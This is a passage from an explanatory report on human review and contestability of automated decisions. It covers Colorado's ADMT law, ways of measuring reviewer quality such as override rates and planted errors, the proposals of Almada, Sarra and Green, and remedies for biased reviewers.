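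From 1 January 2027, a company that uses such technology must tell people when they interact with it. If the outcome is adverse, the company must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask for the personal data used, have factual errors corrected, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Companies must keep records for at least three years. In principle, this deals with much of what stops people from requesting a review, because they are told about the technology when they interact with it and again after an adverse outcome.

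The law has considerable exceptions. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) mentions a "commercially reasonable" limit on the review, which a company might invoke if many people ask for one. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other laws. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, says many health-care bodies are exempt from the general rules but must still offer patients a review of automated decisions about financial assistance. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

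The Colorado attorney general's draft rules of 11 August specified who is qualified to conduct a review and which records to keep, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The draft also offered two competing tests of when the law covers a tool, and the choice between them could put some of the most common recruiting software outside the law. It stressed the independence of the review and the reviewer's authority to override the system (Ogletree Deakins, 2026).

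A revised draft followed on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final rules shortly before they had to comply, and asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. That gives businesses little of the certainty they want, and it does little for an applicant whose reviewer was careless but did not intend a violation.

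In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, another commenter, master's student Kerry Thornhill, points out that telling a job applicant the employer considered "employment information" gives them nothing to investigate. If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can check the record or dispute what counts as relevant. Thornhill also asks for records, made at the time of the review, of what the reviewer actually considered.

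As of late November, Colorado's start date had not changed. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (2026) that California's regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day. Davis Polk cautions in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) that Colorado's date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time.

### A reviewer with 200 files a day

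In an invented case that shows how the standards work, Marta reviews loan refusals for a European bank. When software recommends a refusal, her screen shows the applicant's name, the score and two buttons. She cannot see the applicant's income, debts or payment history. She handles 200 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes without a break, and her bonus depends on agreeing with the software in at least 95% of them.

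| Standard | 200 files a day | No access to inputs | Agreement target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guidance | Doubtful, no fixed minimum | Fails | Fails |
| Spanish criteria | Depends on the length of the files | Fails | Fails |
| EDPS conditions | Depends on the task | Fails | Fails |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No rule on time | Probably fails | Probably fails |

Marta's workload is the hardest problem to condemn under any of these standards, even though it looks like the most obvious abuse, because somebody might be able to check a short file with three relevant facts in 2.4 minutes. The missing inputs are a clearer failure, since she cannot consider data she never sees. Cutting her workload to 20 files would give her 24 minutes for each one but would not give her the missing data.

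The target would hurt applicants even if she could see everything, because it allows her only ten overrides a day. If the software is wrong in 8% of cases, 16 of her 200 files contain a mistake, and even a reviewer who caught them all would have to leave six uncorrected to get her bonus. The AEPD gives a similar example of an organisation that limits how many decisions its staff may dispute.

The GDPR has the most direct legal consequence. A court would probably treat Marta's refusals as solely automated, so the bank would need one of the three exceptions and would usually owe applicants a real reviewer. When Article 26 applies, the bank could also be in breach of the AI Act for giving her too little authority or support. The software's provider might still have complied with Article 14 if its product can display the inputs and the bank chose to hide them. Failing to meet the Dutch, Spanish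 or EDPS guidance carries no separate penalty, but a regulator could use that guidance to decide what the GDPR requires.

Most real cases will be less clear. If a bank dropped the target and showed Marta the inputs, it would pass most of the tests in the table, but she might still approve every refusal without reading it. Somebody would have to measure what she does to find out.

### What an override rate reveals

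The simplest measure is how often reviewers depart from the system's output. The Dutch authority calls it a starting point for further investigation, and the EDPS lists it among the indicators to report to management. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 files and override the system's output in 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| Reviewer | Wrong before review | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Wrong after review |
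|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, accurate system | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Passive, poor system | 200 | 16 | 4 | 188 |
| Overrides at random, poor system | 200 | 4 | 16 | 212 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these reviewers apart. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could result from a good system, passive officers, or a mix of both.

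A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because the professionals in the JRC experiment often overrode the software but their choices were no better. Reviewers could also easily meet an override target by overriding a few files at random, like the third reviewer in the table. Changes in the rate may be more informative. If a faulty update doubles the number of wrong recommendations and the override rate doesn't change, reviewers have probably stopped checking the recommendations.

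Recording overrides can discourage them, as it did in Poland. Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested letting reviewers record that they disagree with the algorithm. If reviewers often disagree but rarely override, the organisation knows they see problems they lack the power or confidence to correct. Reviewers would have to trust that nobody will hold the entries against them.

### Time per case and planted errors

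Short review times are stronger evidence of a bad review than long ones are of a good review. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial rules out a careful reading of most files. An average of ten minutes proves much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Logs of which documents a reviewer opened help a little, but a reviewer who knows about the log can click through every document just to have it recorded.

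Testing reviewers with planted errors comes closer to measuring their skill. The Dutch authority suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation slips misleading data or false outputs into reviewers' work and counts how many they catch. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted them. Because the organisation knows which files are wrong, it can estimate the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which it can't learn from an override rate.

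A test of reviewers needs files known to be correct as well as files with planted errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks on the planted errors alone. The correct files are used to measure how often the reviewer wrongly overrides a recommendation. Someone who overrides at random will reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, while a useful reviewer will reject wrong ones at a much higher rate.

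The bank also has to plant enough errors. At two a day, Marta's bank would need 25 working days to plant 50. If she caught 30 of them, her estimated detection rate would be 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a diligent reviewer from one who approves decisions without checking them, but not to rank two decent reviewers. The bank would also have to make sure that no planted file led to a real decision about anybody.

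Reviewers may also catch planted errors but miss real ones. An error that arises from an applicant's unusual work history is harder to invent and to spot than a misplaced comma. The organisation also decides which answers are correct. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, would have counted a fraud finding based on averaged wages as correct and marked down an employee who rejected it.

A better check on the answer key is to have someone outside the organisation decide a random sample of real cases again, including ones the reviewer approved. This person should not see the first result, and should have more time and be able to contact the affected person. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For Marta that would be 20 files a day, which at half an hour each would take ten hours, longer than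 her own working day. A much smaller sample would be more practical for a bank. Over a few months, even five files a week would show whether she was missing most of the mistakes or only a few, provided the software made enough mistakes to count.

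## Redesigning the process so that decisions can be contested

If Marta's bank found that she missed most of the software's mistakes, it could replace her, but her successor would have the same screen, 200 files and target. Some scholars would rather change the process around the reviewer. Marco Almada and Claudio Sarra want organisations to build systems in which affected people can argue against a decision and get it changed. Ben Green of the University of Michigan wants public agencies to prove that human oversight works before they use the software.

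### Contestability by design

Almada finds in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that people often cannot request a review and that reviewers can make decisions worse. The paper argues that a way to contest decisions must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. One reason is that people make many of the choices behind a decision long before it affects anyone. If a credit model uses applicants' addresses, someone approved that months earlier, and a reviewer looking at one application cannot undo it.

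Almada, quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, argues that a system should at minimum let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention. If third parties can do so, an organisation can act for people who would struggle alone, as the LDH did for French Uber drivers.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a framework, based on a review of papers published between 2016 and 2021. It draws heavily on Almada and adds proposals from other researchers. The table lists the main proposals by stage.

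| Stage | What the organisation must settle | What happens to a later challenge otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review they get | Nobody has the job of answering it |
| Building | How to record the data, rules and model version behind each decision | The reviewer cannot reconstruct the decision |
| Testing | Whether affected people find faults, and whether reviewers improve on the software | Nobody knows if a review is likely to help |
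| Running | How to watch for unfair patterns and learn from successful challenges | The same mistake hits the next person |

At the specification stage, Almada and others would make contestability an acceptance criterion, a condition that software must meet before the client accepts it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, could have refused to accept MiDAS until claimants could get an explanation and reach a person.

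The agency also has to decide how to turn events into data. Almada adopts the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's idea that people should be able to propose alternatives. Michigan treated a quarterly wage total as thirteen equal weekly wages. A claimant at a design meeting could have pointed out that people start and lose jobs mid-quarter, and suggested treating the weekly wages as unknown until the employer supplied them. That change would have removed the basis for many of the accusations.

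Developers need to build the system so that it keeps old versions of the model and logs what the model used for each decision. Otherwise a reviewer who reruns a decision months later may get a different answer from a newer model. Alfrink and colleagues say that even a simple internal log could be a huge improvement. The Dutch inquiry into the childcare benefits model found that outside investigators need such records too.

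Organisations should test the system with the people it will affect, and allow enough time and money for several rounds of changes before launch. Almada also wants them to compare the results of human-controlled and fully automated procedures, since a biased reviewer can produce worse outcomes than the software alone. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases seem to have done this.

Once the system is running, its operators should check for unfair results among groups as well as individuals. Reviewing appeals together can help. Ten complaints about wrong addresses look like separate small errors when read one at a time, but a single faulty database may have caused them all. Alfrink and colleagues also describe a proposal to publish appeal cases, so that people can compare their treatment and find others with the same problem.

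### Who gets a seat at the design meeting

Almada proposes involving affected people through participatory design, in which future users and other stakeholders help shape a technology. When a system affects millions, developers can invite a representative sample or work with organisations that speak for the people concerned. Participants could serve much as jurors do, or sit on a board as elected representatives.

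Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single consultation can become "participation theater". Differences in power are also a problem, because someone who depends on an agency for next month's rent may hesitate to tell its managers that their fraud rules are absurd. People with two jobs and small children are unlikely to volunteer for a series of workshops. Binns objects that review on request favours people with time and confidence, and the same objection applies here, although an organisation could pay participants and recruit them at random.

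Alfrink and colleagues offer the framework, which comes from the literature, as a starting point for testing. Walsh, Leihn and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, complain that contestability has become a mandatory safeguard without a formal definition or concrete guidance for the people who must provide it. They propose a definition, but until regulators settle on one, a company can claim that its system is contestable by design when it has only added a contact form to its website.

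*Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (Almada, 2023) describes a wider trend towards making developers build legal requirements into their software. If developers misread the law, the software will apply their misreading to everybody, so people need to be able to contest the rules in the software as well as its results.

### Sarra's case that a second look is not enough

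A reviewer can have all the authority, competence and independence that the Spanish regulator AEPD looks for and still never speak to the affected person. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that such a review may satisfy the right to human intervention but not the separate right to contest the decision.

Sarra traces the word "contest" to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the moment when the parties called on witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute for a judge to decide. Contesting a decision in this sense means making a reasoned defence that somebody must answer. The organisation therefore owes the person a hearing, a chance to present evidence, and a decision by someone impartial.

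Reading the rights in Article 22 as interchangeable leads to a paradox. Suppose software refuses a loan, the applicant asks for human intervention, and a qualified employee checks the file and confirms the refusal. The lender can now argue that the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant has lost the right to contest it. If she instead contests the decision without asking for a human, the lender might settle the dispute with more software, provided one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. She could contest that result too, but only a request for a human would end the series of automated decisions, and that request might end her right to contest.

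Sarra proposes treating the rights as steps that build on each other, with contestation as the highest. If an employee merely confirms an automated refusal, the decision still counts as automated and the applicant can still contest it. Only a substantial change produces a new, human decision and ends the special safeguards for automated decisions.

This would stop a company from telling an employee to confirm everything. But a lender could still offer €500 to someone who asked for €5,000 and argue that a human had made a new decision. The solution is also one scholar's reading of the GDPR, which courts do not have to follow.

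Sarra's view that what an organisation must explain depends on the dispute is easier to put into practice. An applicant who says a debt belongs to somebody else needs to know where the record came from. If she accepts the record but thinks it unfair to count a debt from when she was 19, she needs the lender's reasons for counting it, which a list of the model's weights would not give her.

Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, raises the concern that human review could be far too much work for a team. If an office made 500,000 automated decisions a year, reviewing each for ten minutes beforehand would take about 83,000 hours, or 52 employees working 1,600 hours a year. If people contested 2% of the decisions and each dispute took two hours, the office would need 20,000 hours, or 12 to 13 employees. Each dispute would take twelve times as long as a prior review, but the total time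 would be about a quarter as much.

The saving depends on most people not contesting their decisions. If 10% did, the disputes would take 100,000 hours, more than checking every decision. An office that pays for hearings therefore has a financial reason to keep its contact form hard to find.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2022) doubts that human oversight can do what governments ask of it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examines 41 documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining "meaningful".

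Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Part of the problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

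Green also objects that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors to the people who use them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

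In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human oversight to allow risk scores in sentencing. Judges could consider a score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score does change some sentences, a judge's discretion does not make it accurate.

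### Proof and approval before use

Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a written justification and get it approved.

To justify using an algorithm, the agency first considers whether the use should be banned however accurate the software is. Green's examples of such uses are facial recognition and predictive policing. For any other use, the agency considers how far the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has performed in rigorous and open tests.

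| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only humans, with software where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only humans, with software where research shows a benefit |

A single case can fall into more than one cell. In Michigan, calculating an overpayment from verified weekly wages needed little judgement, but deciding whether someone meant to deceive the agency needed a lot. Under Green's scheme, the agency might have automated the calculation and left accusations of fraud to its staff.

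An agency that wants humans and software to work together must first show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. It would test the combination on lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who will use it. After launch, it would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body then decides. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

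A small town may be unable to pay for two rounds of experiments, but skipping them can also be expensive, as Michigan's refunds and settlement showed. Towns that use the same product could share a study, although staff in a busier office might behave differently.

Green may also be too pessimistic about reviewers. In many of the experiments he relies on, the reviewers knew little that the software did not. Child protection workers in Allegheny County, who could look up the correct records, resisted many faulty scores. Green acknowledges this result but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. These conflicting findings weaken his general claim, but they also give more reason to test each arrangement where people will use it.

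Public approval does not protect everyone either. People who receive benefits are usually a minority of voters, and voters might well have approved the Dutch risk model just after the television programme about benefit fraud. Green's proposal is also written for governments, and a private insurer does not need a city council's approval.

If agencies treated approving a system as a substitute for individual hearings, those hearings would be the greatest loss. A council might reasonably approve software that is right 97% of the time, but a claimant among the other 3%, whose file contains a stranger's wages, would still need somebody to read her letter. Green does not want to remove human oversight altogether, but he says little about how that claimant would get an answer. Sarra's proposal covers this, so an agency would need parts of both.

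### What affected people say they want

In July and August 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who might face such decisions. All had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had planned to help find illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use. Two papers draw on these interviews, so their interview findings are not independent.

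Participants in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) wanted help making sense of a decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. They wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers about what the information meant, and to get support from other people in the same position. A better explanatory letter would meet only some of these needs.

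The other paper, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, covers how the same people judged the decision-maker. One said, "I want to talk to someone that can understand what I'm afraid of." Many liked having software do the initial screening and a civil servant correct its errors. Only three were interested in human involvement while developers built the system, which may be a problem for Almada's argument. Perhaps few people would come to a design meeting, or perhaps the interviewees had just never considered how much developers decide.

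The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people recruited online. Each read about a city that used AI to look for illegal rentals. In some versions the AI decided alone whether to send a warning, and in others a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. The versions also differed in whether the system applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

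Participants rated the combination of AI and civil servant as more able and more benevolent than AI alone. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, participants also rated the combination as having more integrity. But its average benevolence rating was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −1.68 for AI alone.

The type of model and the source of the data made no clear difference on their own. People who thought the decision-maker was able and honest also tended to find the process fair. Perceived benevolence was not significantly linked to perceived fairness once the researchers accounted for ability and honesty. Some earlier studies had found no significant benefit from adding a human. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this was because the human in those studies only supervised the AI, while the human in their own study made the final decision,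 but they did not test the two roles against each other.

Participants rated how fair the process seemed after reading a description of a civil servant, but nobody measured whether a real one would catch mistakes. A city could probably get the same higher ratings by describing a careful official, even if it gave that official only two seconds per file. Many of Cigna's patients may have been reassured that a doctor had signed their letter. The interviewees owned or controlled a home that they could let to tourists, and nine of the 21 had a background in computer science or engineering. People who depend on benefits may want something else, such as money to live on while the dispute continues.

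### Remedies for a biased or incompetent reviewer

An organisation that knows its reviewers are poor can do more than train them. The table compares six options.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer or panel | One careless or prejudiced person | More staff time | Colleagues share the same blind spot |
| Outside body | Loyalty to the organisation's targets | Fees and delay | No power to change the result |
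| Hiding irrelevant attributes | Prejudice set off by a name or nationality | Editing every file | Other details give the attribute away |
| Auditing outcomes by group | Patterns that no single file reveals | Sensitive data and many cases | Equal totals conceal unequal treatment |
| Automatic referral | People who never ask for a review | A second check on every decision | The check misses what the software missed |
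| No human review | Reviewers who spoil correct decisions | Little money | Nobody notices an unusual case |

A panel can greatly reduce errors if its members make different mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 4% of right ones, raises the number of errors in 1,000 decisions from 50 to 58. If three such reviewers vote independently, the number falls to about 22. But a majority vote also magnifies weaknesses that most reviewers share. Three reviewers who each catch 30% of mistakes would together catch about 22%, and if four in five officials in an office share a prejudice, prejudiced officials will form the majority on about 90% of its three-person panels.

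Sending only the overrides to a second reviewer takes less work than using a panel. In the same example, the first reviewer overrides 68 decisions. If the second reviewer judges those 68 afresh and the original decision stands unless both reviewers agree to override it, about 34 decisions end up wrong. This prevents most of the errors from correct decisions that the first reviewer spoiled, and it requires 68 extra readings, compared with 2,000 for the panel. It cannot correct a mistake that the first reviewer approved, and a second reviewer in a hurry may accept the software's decision without judging the case afresh.

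An outside body would not have a savings target, as the Dutch benefits division did. It could also examine a credit bureau's trade secrets in confidence, a role that Alfrink and colleagues suggest for trusted third parties. But it would also need the power to change decisions and would have to act quickly. The Dutch ombudsman had no power over the debts, and Nick van Terheyden waited months for an independent reviewer.

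Hiding a name or nationality is most useful when the reviewer works only from documents. Even then, a postcode, a school or a gap in employment can reveal what the organisation removed, and sometimes the hidden fact explains the case, as when a woman missed a deadline because she was giving birth. Hiding attributes also conflicts with Sarra's hearing, since people reveal a lot about themselves when they speak. An organisation could have one person judge the edited file and another hear the applicant, but it would have to pay a second salary.

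Audits that compare groups need many files. If a reviewer overturns 10% of refusals for one group and 6% for another, 200 files from each group would show 20 overturned refusals against 12, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 files from each, it would be 100 against 60, which is unlikely to be chance. The auditors still have to find out whether the groups' cases were alike. Balanced totals can also hide two biases that offset each other, as in the JRC experiment. An audit helps people already refused only if somebody reopens their files.

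Automatic referral sends decisions to a reviewer even when the people affected don't request it. Almada and others suggest running decisions through a second automated system outside the organisation's control and sending a human the cases where the two systems disagree. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the second system flags 60% of those and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer described above would get 775 files, correct 180 wrong decisions and wrongly change 19 right ones. That would leave 339 wrong decisions, compared with 580 under universal prior review. The benefit disappears if both systems were trained on the same faulty records, because they would make the same mistakes.

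Dropping human review makes sense where tests show that it adds more errors than it removes. In Green's table, this is most likely where the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgement. Under Article 22, a company could usually drop only review before a decision takes effect, not review on request. Marta's bank could stop showing her 200 refusals a day and let her spend half an hour with each of 16 people who object. The bank would then have to meet the GDPR's conditions for automated decisions. Applicants who do not object would lose a check that had probably never protected them, along with any chance that the bank would later improve it.
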